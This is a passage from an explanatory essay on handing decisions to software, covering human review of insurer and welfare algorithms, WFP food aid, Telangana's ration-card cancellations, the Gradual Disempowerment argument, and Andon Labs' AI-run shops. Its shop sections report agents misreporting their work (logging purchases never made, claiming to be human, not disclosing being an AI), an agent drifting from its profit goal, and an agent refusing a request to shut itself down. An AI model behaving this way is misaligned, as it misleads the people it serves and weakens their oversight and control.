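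Even so, when insurers reverse 95% of the denials that patients challenge, something is wrong with the first decision, the paperwork or both, and the denials still stand for patients who did not appeal. The inspector general concluded that insurers had initially denied some patients medically necessary care, and recommended that Medicare's administrators fix any problems in the first review.

### How many errors review can catch

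A simple formula brings the two routes together:

share of errors caught = share of cases properly reviewed × chance of noticing an error × chance that the override takes effect.

Suppose an agency's program makes 3,000 errors among 100,000 decisions. Reviewers examine every case properly, notice 30% of the errors and change the outcome in half of those. They correct 3,000 × 1 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 450 errors, and the other 2,550, or 85%, go through. The agency could still truthfully announce that a qualified person reviews every decision.

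Workload lowers the first factor, automation bias lowers the second, and targets or discipline lower the third. Fear of blame can also lower the third, since a reviewer may notice an error and keep quiet. Because the factors multiply, a low one limits how much improving the others can help. With perfect noticing, the same reviewers would catch 1,500 errors. To catch more, they would need their employer to let them act on what they saw.

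The formula leaves out the harm that reviewers do when they change good decisions. In the example, 97,000 of the program's decisions are right. If reviewers mistakenly object to just 1% of them and half of these objections take effect, they spoil 485 good decisions, more than the 450 errors they correct. When errors are rare, review improves results overall only if reviewers object to very few correct decisions. This partly supports step 2 of the five-step argument, in which managers discourage overrides because overrides do harm on average.

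However, the comparison treats all mistakes as equally serious, and often they are not. Two unnecessary days in a nursing facility cost money, while sending a frail patient home two days early may put her back in hospital. An organisation can account for this by making it easy to override a recommendation when wrongly overriding it would do less harm than wrongly following it. The rule that coordinators may approve care but not deny it does this, provided managers do not penalise approvals.

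### What genuine review requires

Each factor requires an organisation to supply something. Managers can calculate in advance how much staff time they need to review every case properly. At 20 minutes a case, 100,000 decisions need about 33,000 hours, or roughly 21 full-time reviewers working 1,600 hours a year. With five reviewers, the agency can properly examine about 24,000 cases, and the number of errors caught falls from 450 to 108. The agency would do better to acknowledge this limit and choose the cases carefully than to have five people sign all 100,000. If a quick check could identify 24,000 cases containing 60% of the errors, the same five people would catch 270.

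Noticing errors depends on skill and on having something to compare with the program's answer. The mammography results suggest keeping experienced reviewers even when routine figures show no benefit from them, and the example of the hotline staff shows that information from outside the program is useful. For a patient in a nursing facility, a reviewer could talk to the therapist and the family before looking at the predicted discharge date.

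Explanations of a program's reasoning are a poor safeguard against its errors. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues randomly assigned 457 American hospital clinicians to see AI predictions with or without images highlighting what had influenced the model. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When explanations were added, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI. This was not a significant improvement, even though some of the explanations highlighted features irrelevant to the diagnosis.

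A reviewer needs the authority to override the program without asking permission from someone whose own target depends on her decision. Her employer can still judge her work by later outcomes and the quality of her reasons, but a target for agreement with the program would penalise even correct overrides. An override also has to come before the patient needs the care. A patient who wins an appeal after leaving the facility may get the money back, but by then she has missed the care or her family has had to find the money for it. A legal duty to have a person decide achieves little if that person can meet it just by signing the program's recommendation on time.

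Finally, somebody has to record what happened after each override and after a sample of the recommendations that reviewers accepted. Without these records, nobody can interpret full compliance like that in Sierra Leone. Accepted recommendations are harder to study because most draw no complaints, so an agency has to pay independent reviewers to reopen closed cases.

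## What makes delegation grow: food aid, competition and lost skills

Independent reviewers cost money, and funding for the organisations that distribute food aid has been falling fast. The World Food Programme (WFP), the United Nations' food agency, received $10 billion in contributions in 2024 and $6 billion in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *UN warns of ‘unprecedented’ gaps in global food aid amid funding cuts* (2026). An agency that has lost so much funding has strong reasons to use software but few spare staff to check it.

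### From forecast to delivery

Food aid involves forecasting hunger, choosing districts, choosing households, checking identities and delivering the food. WFP makes its forecasts with HungerMap Live, a public website it launched in 2020. allAfrica reports that the first version could estimate hunger in countries with poor data but had little ability to predict it. In April 2026 WFP released version 2.0, which uses rainfall, flood risk, food prices, conflict and nutrition to forecast where hunger will worsen. *New food alert platform helps humanitarians combat hunger* (de Bray, 2026) reports that it covers more than 50 countries. The data come from more than 300 WFP analysts, from governments and from the IPC, the standard international scale for the severity of hunger.

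Officials usually decide whether a warning justifies spending money, but a forecast can also release money more directly. Kapila, in a commentary for The National, mentions flood predictions in Bangladesh that triggered cash payments to households before the water arrived. If officials set the trigger beforehand, they don't have to decide whether to pay for each flood. Kapila says less than 0.5% of funding goes to such early action.

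Choosing districts is harder, because food sent to one district is not available to another. In Somalia, 6 million people face crisis levels of hunger, and WFP can reach about one in ten people in need. Its staff used HungerMap Live to identify Burhakaba, a district about 180 kilometres northwest of Mogadishu, as an urgent case, then provided food to 48,000 people there and nutrition support to 3,000 women and children. Simon Renk, the agency's head of analysis in Somalia, told UN News that the warning came before malnutrition could lead to displacement or death, although dangerously malnourished children fill the district's medical centres. The platform helps staff decide which communities to help first and whether they need cash or specialised nutrition, but it does not replace assessment on the ground.

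This account comes from the agency and does not compare the district chosen with the software to the one staff would have chosen without it. If the two were equally hungry, the forecast saved time but did not improve the choice. Kapila also warns that a model trained on past aid may give neglected crises a low priority because donors neglected them before.

Staff cannot use a district forecast to decide which families to feed. Magan Naidoo, WFP's chief data officer, described many uses of AI in an interview, *AI is an accelerator, not replacement for humans* (Mukherjee, 2026), including identity checks but not choosing households. WFP compares photographs of the people it has registered to find anyone who appears twice. Human teams took an immense amount of time to do this and still made errors. The agency holds records on more than 31 million people in 59 countries, according to *Uncovering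 the Humanitarian and Nonprofit Sector's AI Governance Crisis* (Nhando, 2026). If a program mistakes two sisters for one person, one of them can lose her food.

Kapila describes two Rohingya refugees with problems of this kind. Razia lost her place on a food register by mistake. A chatbot passed her case to a person who could decide it, and she was back on the register within a day. Azmat, an elderly man who could not update his biometric record, lost his support and could not reach anyone able to restore it.

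At the delivery stage, WFP uses AI to plan supply routes, while people drive the lorries and hand out the food. The International Rescue Committee (IRC), another aid organisation, plans a pilot in Somalia that will use satellite images to find children missing from census records and adjust vaccine delivery routes. Annan (2026), the IRC's research chief, says in *I'm a humanitarian leader who's all in on AI. Here's why* that this could reach 10% to 20% more children and cut the cost per child by a quarter, though there are no results yet.

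### How budget cuts act twice

WFP wanted $13 billion to help 110 million people in 2026. By November the appeal was only half funded, and the agency had lowered its target for 2027 to 91 million people, as Reuters' *UN cuts food aid target despite looming hunger crisis* (2026) reported. The new target covers about a third of the 266 million people who face acute hunger. "We're leaving people behind," said Matthew Hollingworth, a WFP assistant executive director, in WAM's *WFP will require $12.1 billion to assist 91 million people in 2027* (2026).

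The cuts also remove people who could check the choices. In April 2025, WFP told staff it would have to cut its workforce by 25% to 30%, which could affect about 6,000 posts by 2026, according to Lrytas' *JT Pasaulio maisto programa dėl sumažėjusio finansavimo atleis ketvirtadalį darbuotojų* (2025). Kapila writes that agencies across the sector have cut a third of their staff and closed hundreds of field offices.

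A hypothetical example shows how the two effects combine. An agency has registered 10,000 hungry families and can feed 6,000. Its 20 field officers can each visit 200 families a season, enough to check all 4,000 refusals for mistakes. Then the agency loses 40% of its food budget and 30% of its officers. It now feeds 3,600 families and refuses 6,400, but the remaining 14 officers can visit only 2,800. The share of refusals that an officer checks falls from 100% to 44%, although nobody has decided to trust the software more.

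According to Kapila, long-standing systems for monitoring food security and health, which produce the data that AI needs, were among the first things lost to the aid cuts. Forecasts may therefore become less reliable just as fewer people are available to question them.

Aid workers have also adopted AI without waiting for their employers. Nhando describes a survey of 2,539 aid workers in 144 countries, in which 93% had used AI tools and 70% used them weekly or daily. Most relied on commercial products such as ChatGPT, almost always on their own initiative, and only 22% worked for organisations with a formal AI policy. The survey measured use of any kind, including drafting emails, so it does not show that chatbots are deciding who receives food. But a manager who doesn't know which AI tools her staff use cannot tell whether those tools have influenced a list of recipients.

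Naidoo calls WFP's approach "human augmentation, not human replacement". He was talking about programs that draft press releases for people to approve, and he said they added capacity without new hiring. Over time, not hiring can have the same effect as replacement, because fewer people learn the work. Still, his description may well be accurate for most of the agency's work.

Kapila thinks current AI could replace a tenth of the human effort in humanitarian work, which suggests that replacement will remain limited. Kapila estimates that about 60% of the effort is physical work in camps, convoys and clinics, and perhaps 40% is administration and logistics. Some industries have reported efficiency gains of about 25% from AI, and a quarter of 40% is a tenth. These proportions are rough, and better systems could raise the estimate. The estimate also covers only labour, not control over decisions.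 Deciding which families stay on a food register takes far less work than driving rice to them, so software could take over the most important decisions while replacing only a small part of the workforce.

Some organisations keep human review despite shortages. For six months, the IRC tested an AI assistant in its information service for displaced people in Greece, Italy, El Salvador and Kenya. Staff scored the assistant's answers for safety and suitability, and the share that passed rose from 52% to 77%. Staff reported working about 70% faster with it, but the IRC still kept a person between the assistant and every client and never gave it the most sensitive questions. Staff could identify the bad answers because they already knew what a good answer looked like.

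### A food register in Telangana

The Indian state of Telangana went further than WFP did with its forecasts and used software to help decide which households could receive subsidised food. Its system, Samagra Vedika, began in 2016 as a police tool in Hyderabad. The state tried it on food cards the same year and had extended it to most welfare schemes by 2018, according to the Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024).

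A family qualifies for a food card if its income is below a limit and it owns no four-wheeled vehicle or business, among other conditions. Officials used to check this by visiting homes and examining documents. Samagra Vedika instead searches up to 30 government databases for evidence that a family is ineligible. Names and addresses are often spelled differently across these databases, so the system has to estimate which records belong to the same person, a technique called *entity resolution*.

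Amnesty International (2024) describes how software usually matches records. The software first cleans the records and groups those that could match, because comparing every food card with every vehicle would take too long. It then scores how similar each pair is, and a machine-learning model estimates whether the two records describe the same person. The matching records are then combined into one profile. A strict standard for a match misses some car owners, while a loose one wrongly lists some people without cars as owners.

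Even a program with a small error rate can take cards away from many families by mistake. Suppose that 1 million families hold cards and 20,000 of them own a car. A program that finds 95% of the owners and wrongly tags 1% of the others will remove 19,000 families correctly and 9,800 by mistake. About a third of the families that lose their cards will not own a car, even though the program misclassified only about 1% of all families.

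One such match affected Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow who peels garlic for a living. The state had cancelled her card in 2016. In 2021 it rejected her application for a new one because Samagra Vedika had confused her husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. With help from a charity, she traced the car to its real owner. Officials accepted that the software had made an error but then told her, also wrongly, that her family's income was too high. In January 2024 she was still waiting for a new card.

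Officials could disagree with the software about an applicant only if they gave reasons and evidence, but they could accept its answer without either. Cancellations seem to have involved even less review. When the state's lawyer told the Supreme Court of India that a "system check" had preceded the cancellations, Justice B.R. Gavai replied that this was "like a computer deciding whose ration card is bogus or not", as The Siasat Daily's *Supreme Court expresses displeasure over Telangana govt’s cancelling 19 lakh ration cards* reports.

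Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in the state's information technology department, defended the system to the investigators as an improvement on the old visits, which he said depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. That is a serious argument, since a corrupt inspector can also take food from a poor family. But the state refused to release the program's source code, saying that the company that built the program had rights over the code. Amnesty International tried to audit the software but had to give up because it could not get access. Outsiders therefore cannot compare the software's mistakes with those of the inspectors.

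### How many families lost food by mistake

Telangana cancelled 1,861,171 cards after 2014, according to a state affidavit that The Caravan describes. Samagra Vedika cannot have caused all of these cancellations, because some came before 2016 and many followed a search for duplicates that used Aadhaar, India's national identity numbers.

On 27 April 2022, in *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana*, the Supreme Court of India ordered field verification of the cards that the state had cancelled under central government directives of 2016. A lower court had dismissed the case because the pandemic lockdown was over. The state received 491,899 applications for verification. By July it had processed 205,734 and approved 15,471 of those, or 7.5%.

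The investigators treat 7.5% as the minimum share of wrong cancellations, but the share among all cancelled cards could be lower if families with good cases were more likely to apply. It could be higher if many eligible families had moved, died or never heard about the review. The state put its error rate below 5%, but that figure measures something different, namely how often the software matched a house or vehicle to the wrong person. If 7.5% of the 1.86 million cancellations were wrong, there would be about 140,000 mistakes. The approvals known by July 2022 amount to less than 1% of all cancellations.

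A favourable ruling did not always bring food quickly. Maher Bee, whose husband cannot drive because polio paralysed his left leg, had also lost out because of a car the family did not own. In November 2023 the High Court of Telangana ruled that she was eligible for a card, but only when the state next issued new ones. The state soon invited applications and vetted them with the same software, according to The South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024). Hindustan Times' *Telangana CM Reddy launches smart ration cards for 10.5 million families* reports that the state issued 1,632,810 cards, covering about 6.1 million people, between January 2025 and the launch of a new type of card. The total does not separate families who regained a card from those who had never held one.

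### Four economic pressures

The cancellations reduced the state's spending on subsidies, and the company that built the software advertises large savings to governments. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes four broader pressures that could lead organisations to keep handing decisions to AI.

The first is competition. Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI will eventually make better and faster decisions about investments, supply chains and resources, and that companies which insist on close human oversight will then lose business to those that do not. This pressure applies less directly to food aid, because a Telangana family cannot take its food card to a rival state government, and WFP competes for donors rather than for the people it feeds. Lack of money can also push a public agency to reduce human oversight, but keeping its reviewers will not put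 it out of business.

AI is also much easier to copy than human expertise, because a planner needs years of training while another copy of a program needs only more computing power. Amnesty International lists similar welfare systems in Haryana, Tamil Nadu, Karnataka, and Jammu and Kashmir. Copying can spread a faulty matching rule to millions of families, but it can spread a correction just as easily if someone finds the fault and the owner agrees to fix it.

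Kulveit and colleagues also point to gaps in regulation. An employer has to follow rules on wages, safety and taxes when it hires a person, but faces few equivalent rules when it uses AI. Telangana had a related gap in accountability. SQ Masood, the activist who brought the Supreme Court case, says that local officials used to give people answers but now "just don't know".

Finally, organisations may stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, and young people may avoid careers in planning for the same reason. The resulting shortage of planners would make automation more necessary, even if the software turned out worse than expected.

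### Why an organisation may drop review

An organisation can have a financial reason to stop checking decisions even when the checks are worth far more than they cost. Suppose that checking a case costs $20 and prevents an error in 1% of cases. Each error would cost the organisation $500 in complaints and corrections and the person affected $10,000. For 100,000 cases, the costs are as follows.

| Cost | Check every case | Check none |
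|---|---|---|
| Staff time for checks | $2 million | $0 |
| Organisation's losses from 1,000 errors | $0 | $0.5 million |
| Losses to the people affected | $0 | $10 million |
| Total for the organisation | $2 million | $0.5 million |
| Total for everyone | $2 million | $10.5 million |

Dropping the checks saves the organisation $1.5 million but leaves society as a whole $8.5 million worse off. If two companies offered this service, the one without checks could charge $15 less per case, and a customer who saw only the price would choose it. Competition could therefore eliminate the checks even if the managers of both companies thought them worthwhile. The organisation would break even on checking if each error cost it $2,000 instead of $500, so liability could change its decision without covering the whole harm.

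Telangana had even less incentive to find mistakes, because each wrongly cancelled card saved the state the cost of subsidised rice.

An aid agency has a better reason to limit its checks, because the money might otherwise buy food. In the example, preventing one error takes 100 checks, which cost $2,000 and save the agency $500, for a net cost of $1,500. WFP's request for 2027 is about $133 for each person it plans to help, so $1,500 could support about 11 people for a year. Their hunger matters as much as that of the person the checks would protect, so an agency that checked every case on these terms could do more harm than good.

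Checking some people may still be worthwhile. If the agency can identify a group of cases in which a check prevents an error 4% of the time, 100 checks will prevent four errors and save $2,000, which is as much as the checks cost. An obvious place to start would be matches between people with similar but not identical names, like the one that led to Bismillah Bee losing her food.

### Lost skills and how to rebuild them

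Even selective review needs people who know the work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that investment in human skill will fall, but they do not measure how much skill organisations have lost after automation or how long it takes to recover. The available evidence is indirect. In the mammography experiment, experience helped most when the software was wrong, and during the pandemic, British surgeons who had kept in practice chose liver recipients themselves.

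In a court-ordered review about six years after it introduced Samagra Vedika, Telangana processed more than 200,000 applications in roughly three months. If officials carried out the field visits properly, the state had kept its capacity to check families by hand and had not been using it. But checking at a family's home whether they own a car is a fairly ordinary skill. Planning food deliveries across a country at war takes much longer to learn, so a successful return to home visits is weak evidence that an agency could rebuild its planning staff.

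How quickly an agency rebuilds lost skills can depend heavily on how many experts remain. For example, if an agency with 100 planners stops hiring when it adopts a planning program, and 15% of the remaining planners leave each year, it will have 44 after five years and 20 after ten. If training a planner takes three years, each experienced planner can teach two recruits at a time, and nobody leaves during training, an agency that resumes hiring after five years can have 132 planners three years later. One that waits ten years will have only 60 after the first round of training and will need a second round to get back to 100. If no planners are left, it will have to find teachers elsewhere.

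These figures are invented, and former employees, other agencies and good written records could speed up the recovery. But the figures still give an agency a reason to keep some planners in practice, for instance by having them plan one region's deliveries by hand each quarter.

### From local dependence to loss of control

Gradual disempowerment would be a much wider problem than one agency being unable to plan without its software and, according to Kulveit and colleagues, it would be permanent. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human workers. If AI does the work, governments and companies will have less need to keep people satisfied. People's loss of influence over one system can then spread to another, as when companies that profit from AI use their wealth to shape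 the laws that might restrain them.

People who depend on food aid have already lost most of this influence. WFP does not need their labour or money, and they cannot vote out the governments that fund it. Yet those governments have fed tens of millions of them, which counts against the claim that people must be economically useful to receive help. Such help can still be insecure, as contributions fell from $10 billion to $6 billion in one year. The example supports the worry about lost leverage more than the claim that abandonment is inevitable.

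The economist Tyler Cowen called the argument one of the smarter ones he had seen but was "very far from convinced". The blogger thezvi quotes and answers his objections in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. Cowen asks when humans were ever in control. Thezvi replies that no single body was in charge, but human preferences and decisions still did most to shape what happened, and a system that failed people badly enough eventually had to change because it needed their cooperation. This seems right as far as it goes, since people can lose that kind of influence even if they never had full control.

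Cowen also doubts that AI systems will collude against humans. He argues that systems in China and America are unlikely to cooperate much, so checks and balances are more likely. But Kulveit and colleagues do not assume collusion. Companies can all reduce human oversight because each fears losing business to the others. As thezvi points out, AI systems that keep one another in check would not necessarily protect people.

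A stronger objection comes from Cowen, who asks why cheap AI would not leave many people owning their own systems, with plenty of checks among them. thezvi replies that owners will increasingly let AI systems act on their own, because those who insist on directing them will lose to those who don't. The paper does not state this assumption. If it is true, owning a system will not guarantee control over it. But thezvi mostly asserts the assumption, which needs evidence from each kind of organisation. It is more plausible for trading companies that compete every second than for a state food register with no competitor. Despite severe financial pressure, the IRC chose to keep people between its assistant and its clients.

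Local dependence would become a general loss of control only if the institutions that can correct a failing agency also weakened. In Telangana, these institutions worked slowly and incompletely. Journalists and charities found the errors, and the Supreme Court made the state reopen cases. Voters had replaced the governing party by the time the investigation appeared, but the new government used the same software because it saw advantages in continuing, although it had the authority to stop. Internationally, donor governments decided how much food aid to fund, and no forecast could make up for their cuts. A WFP official, Rania Dagash-Kamara, said in June 2026 that the agency could not "optimise" a 75% shortfall.

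Telangana's next system may reduce the state's ability to correct its own mistakes. According to Sakshi Post's *Telangana*, the government plans a single welfare database that AI will update continuously, partly so that it can rely less on manual verification. A death certificate, for example, would automatically update the related welfare records. This could stop payments to people who have died and spare families some paperwork. But if the state also cuts the staff who visit homes, there may be nobody left to carry out another field review if a court orders one.

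## AI agents as managers of shops and staff

Software proposes how much of each medicine Sierra Leone's clinics receive, but people still do the management, such as hiring drivers, paying for fuel and finding another route when a bridge is down. Managers make plans, spend money, hire and direct staff, and handle problems the plans didn't cover. Much of this is also allocation, since budgets and staff hours are limited. If software could do this work too, an organisation could hand over planning, spending and staffing as well as the calculation of quantities.

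A fixed formula can't manage anything. The British liver formula, for example, only returns a score for each patient. An *AI agent* receives a goal and tools such as email, a phone line and a payment card, then chooses the steps itself. If its owner tells it to open a shop, it may advertise for staff, order candles or call a painter without having been given those steps. This lets it respond to surprises but also makes it harder to review. A committee that has studied a formula knows how it will rank every future patient, but it can't know what an agent will order next, even after reading the agent's last hundred orders.

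### The office shop

In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, let one of them run a small shop in its San Francisco lunchroom. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI in real businesses, built the equipment and stocked the shelves. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that in the first phase the agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

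The second phase went much better. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes a chart of weekly results with heavy losses in April and May 2025 and steady profits from October. By then Anthropic had moved Claudius to newer models, rewritten its instructions and given it customer records, a web browser and an inventory list with the purchase price of each item. An agent called Clothius took over branded clothing and gifts, and another, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and set sales targets.

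Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to procedures. Claudius had been quoting low prices and optimistic delivery times on the spot, and the new instructions made it research both before answering. The AI chief executive probably helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% after its arrival, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots, which suggests that one AI system may miss another's mistakes when reviewing its work.

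The shop's accounts don't show which change ended the losses, because Anthropic kept altering the set-up. The employees who shopped there also grew tired of pressing for discounts, and Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine that made some of the tungsten cubes profitable. The improvement could have come entirely from the new model, the new tools or the drop in haggling. Running four shops in the same weeks, one for each combination of old or new model and old or new tools, would separate the effects of the model and the tools.

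Such comparisons are easy to run in simulation, where researchers can repeat a test with one thing changed. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench, a model runs an imaginary vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. In the 2025 paper that introduced it, the best models made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong, for example after it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. However, a simulation contains only the surprises its makers thought of, and Anthropic says simulations "only get you so far".

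In the office, the agents met situations that few programmers would have written into a test. An employee proposed a contract that fixed the price of a large quantity of onions for January, and both Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to sign until a colleague pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It also accepted an employee's unsupported claim about a vote and announced that a man called Mihir was now chief executive. People had to undo each of these decisions. They also controlled the money, since Claudius could not pay suppliers and had to check with a person before every purchase.

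### Andon Market

Andon Labs gave the agent running its next shop, Andon Market, its own money to spend. The shop opened in San Francisco in April 2026. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), the company gave the agent, named Luna, a budget of $100,000, a payment card and internet access, and told it to start a shop and run it profitably. Luna, which runs on a Claude model, chose the brand, the stock, the prices and the opening hours. It works through email, a phone line and the shop's security cameras.

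Luna posted job advertisements, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two people. It also found painters on the review site Yelp, instructed them by phone and paid them when they finished, as NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees* reports. A program that only ranks or forecasts could not have carried out these long chains of ordinary tasks.

Luna did worse at purchasing and scheduling. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and listed them as merchandise. It scheduled no one for three days, so the shop stayed shut. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, adds that Luna bought too many kinds of scented candle and understaffed a busy weekend until people at Andon Labs discussed it with Luna.

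Applicants could also be misled, because Luna didn't always tell them that it was an AI, though it did say so when one of them remarked that he couldn't see its face. Andon Labs' agents have also made false statements. In Stockholm, one told a barista to prepare for an event for 150 people that nobody had planned. Another, buying supplies for a conference, recorded purchases it hadn't made. Andon Market's website called Luna the "Owner" of an "AI-owned" boutique, although Andon Labs had signed the lease.

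### How Luna came to dismiss a worker

In August 2026, Andon Labs announced that the AI agent Luna had decided to dismiss an employee, the first such case the company knew of. Perrigo (2026) covered the case for TIME in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*. The conversation logs show that people did much of the deciding.

Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* describes how Luna came to recommend firing a worker. Luna had written a staff handbook under which three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days could lead to a written warning, and further lateness to dismissal. One worker then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts and opened the shop 68 minutes late one Sunday. Luna kept excusing the lateness because the handbook was no longer in its working memory. After an Andon Labs employee told it to look for the handbook, Luna found it and proposed a verbal warning. The employee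 replied that people had already spoken to the worker several times and asked Luna to consider whether the job was "really the right fit". Luna then recommended dismissal, and Andon Labs staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

The company's co-founder Lukas Petersson conceded that this was "a leading question", according to The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* (2026). People steered the program towards a proposal and then approved it, so their approval was hardly an independent check. The risk for workers is that an employer could use such a process to present its own decision as a machine's. Andon Labs says most models would have done the same as Luna, but if they all received the same leading question, their agreement would be weak evidence.

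The case also shows how an agent can monitor staff. When the worker sent a message about going out during a shift, Luna told them to come straight back, checked the front-door camera and recorded that the shop was open and empty. It called this a "significant performance issue" in its notes. An agent that is lenient in conversation can therefore still keep a record of a worker's lapses, and it can check the cameras more often than a human manager would have time to.

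Staff have some practical control over Luna because they can see the shop and it mostly can't. Felix Carson, who works there, sometimes ignores its requests to check something in the back because that would leave the sales floor unattended. Luna has also repeatedly asked him to remove a built-in electrical cover that it mistook for a loose coaster. "It's almost like I'm running the store," he said in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). He called Luna a "decent manager" who is flexible about time off, but he spoke more harshly to TIME about working for an AI. Mint's *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store* quotes him as saying, "It's nauseating, but I'm here because I need work."

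### The shop's losses

After five months, $61,186 of the original $100,000 remained. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) puts the shop's revenue over that period at about $20,000 and the cost of the AI at about the same. That revenue works out to about $130 a day, while Luna had estimated that the shop needed $500 a day to break even. High prices may be part of the problem, as Luna charged $48 for a history book that normally sells for $25.

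The real loss is probably larger than the fall in the balance. If the revenue went into the account, the shop spent about $59,000 from it. Five months' rent at $7,500 a month comes to $37,500, and the cost of the AI brings the total to $57,500. That would leave about $1,500 for all the stock, furniture, painters and wages. Unless the landlord waived much of the rent, Andon Labs must have paid some of these bills from other funds.

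Luna predicted a profit within three months of opening. The founders thought this unlikely, but KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that they planned to replace the model as better ones appeared and hoped to make a profit at some point in the three-year lease. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except marketing for Andon Labs. If he is right, the company can tolerate mistakes by Luna that would lead an ordinary owner to step in or close the shop.

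### The Stockholm café

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026 with an AI agent named Mona as manager, which at first ran on Google's Gemini. The company told Mona to run the café profitably, be friendly and work out the details for itself. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, secured a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with bakeries. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins, and on some days it ordered bread too late for the baristas to make sandwiches. Andon Labs blamed the limited *context window*, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. When an old order dropped out of the window, Mona had no record of it.

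Some errors had more to do with the kitchen's equipment than with memory. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs as saying that Mona ordered 120 eggs even though the café had no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, but staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode.

By May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, much of it on setup. It was still struggling six months later. On most days it made fewer than ten sales, and on many of those days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*.

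Mona's decision to stop ordering any fresh food may explain some of this. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) reports that Mona made the decision in the summer after noticing that unsold pastries were going to waste. In November the only food on the counter was a wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature, even though Andon Labs had moved Mona to a newer OpenAI model. A barista said lunchtime customers asked for food, found none and left.

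Mona had solved the waste problem by stocking too little, which was a worse problem that its sales records couldn't show. If a café has no buns to sell, its records wrongly suggest that nobody wants any. Sierra Leone's system avoids this error by discarding records from months when a clinic ran out. The baristas in Stockholm had the missing information because they saw customers walk out.

The company had set profit as the goal, and Mona had in effect replaced it with avoiding waste, which is normally only a means of making a profit. This is a small example of one part of step 4 of the five-step argument, that people can lose control of an objective without deciding to hand it over. It isn't an example of step 5, since anyone at Andon Labs could have ordered the buns.

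### What Andon Labs handed over

At a conference in June, Petersson said these businesses had no human decision-makers. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports this claim and notes that Andon Labs itself employs the San Francisco staff, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. People handle personnel matters and arrange payment when Luna cancels a shift. They have had to intervene several times because Luna didn't reliably follow labour law. The café passed a Swedish labour inspection, but given the interventions in San Francisco, this doesn't prove that an agent could have met the rules without human help.

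The level of delegation therefore varied from one decision to another.

| Decision | Who decided | Level of delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases for Anthropic's office shop | The agent proposed each purchase and a person approved it | Close to default |
| Stock and prices at Andon Market and the café | The agent decided and placed the orders | Decision without review |
| Shifts at Andon Market | The agent decided, and people sometimes corrected it | Mostly decision without review |
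| The dismissal | The agent recommended it after prompting, and people carried it out | Advice |
| The goal of making a profit | Andon Labs | None |

People could still take back control of all of these businesses. Andon Labs swapped the model behind Mona for a competitor's, and it could end either experiment by cancelling the agent's card and accounts, though it would still owe the rent.

Before the conference, about 25 journalists tested Vendo, an Andon Labs agent, and one of them asked it to terminate itself and hand control to a human. Vendo refused, but an agent that shut down whenever a customer asked would be useless. Vendo had also rejected a forged letter claiming official approval. The refusal would have been alarming if the order had come from the owner, or if Vendo could have stopped the owner from cutting off its access.

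### Software that already manages workers

Ordinary employers have delegated parts of management on a much larger scale, usually to simpler software. For a 2025 study, the OECD surveyed more than 6,000 firms in six countries about *algorithmic management*, the use of software to instruct, monitor or evaluate staff. About 90% of the American firms used at least one such tool, compared with about 40% of the Japanese firms. Managers often thought the tools improved their decisions, but some worried that it was unclear who was accountable or that they couldn't follow a tool's logic. The definition is broad enough to include both firms that use a program to draw up rotas and firms that let software rate their staff.

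A simple program can enforce rules more strictly than an AI agent. Luna's attendance rule requires only a count of late arrivals, and someone who is late for 17 of 23 shifts must have been late for the third time by the ninth shift. A program that compared clock-in times with the rota would probably have flagged this worker within weeks, without having to keep a handbook in memory. It would have flagged someone whose train had broken down just as quickly. What happens to workers in such a firm depends on whether their supervisor can dismiss the flag, and a supervisor who has to meet a discipline target is in much the same position as an insurance reviewer with a target for lengths of stay.

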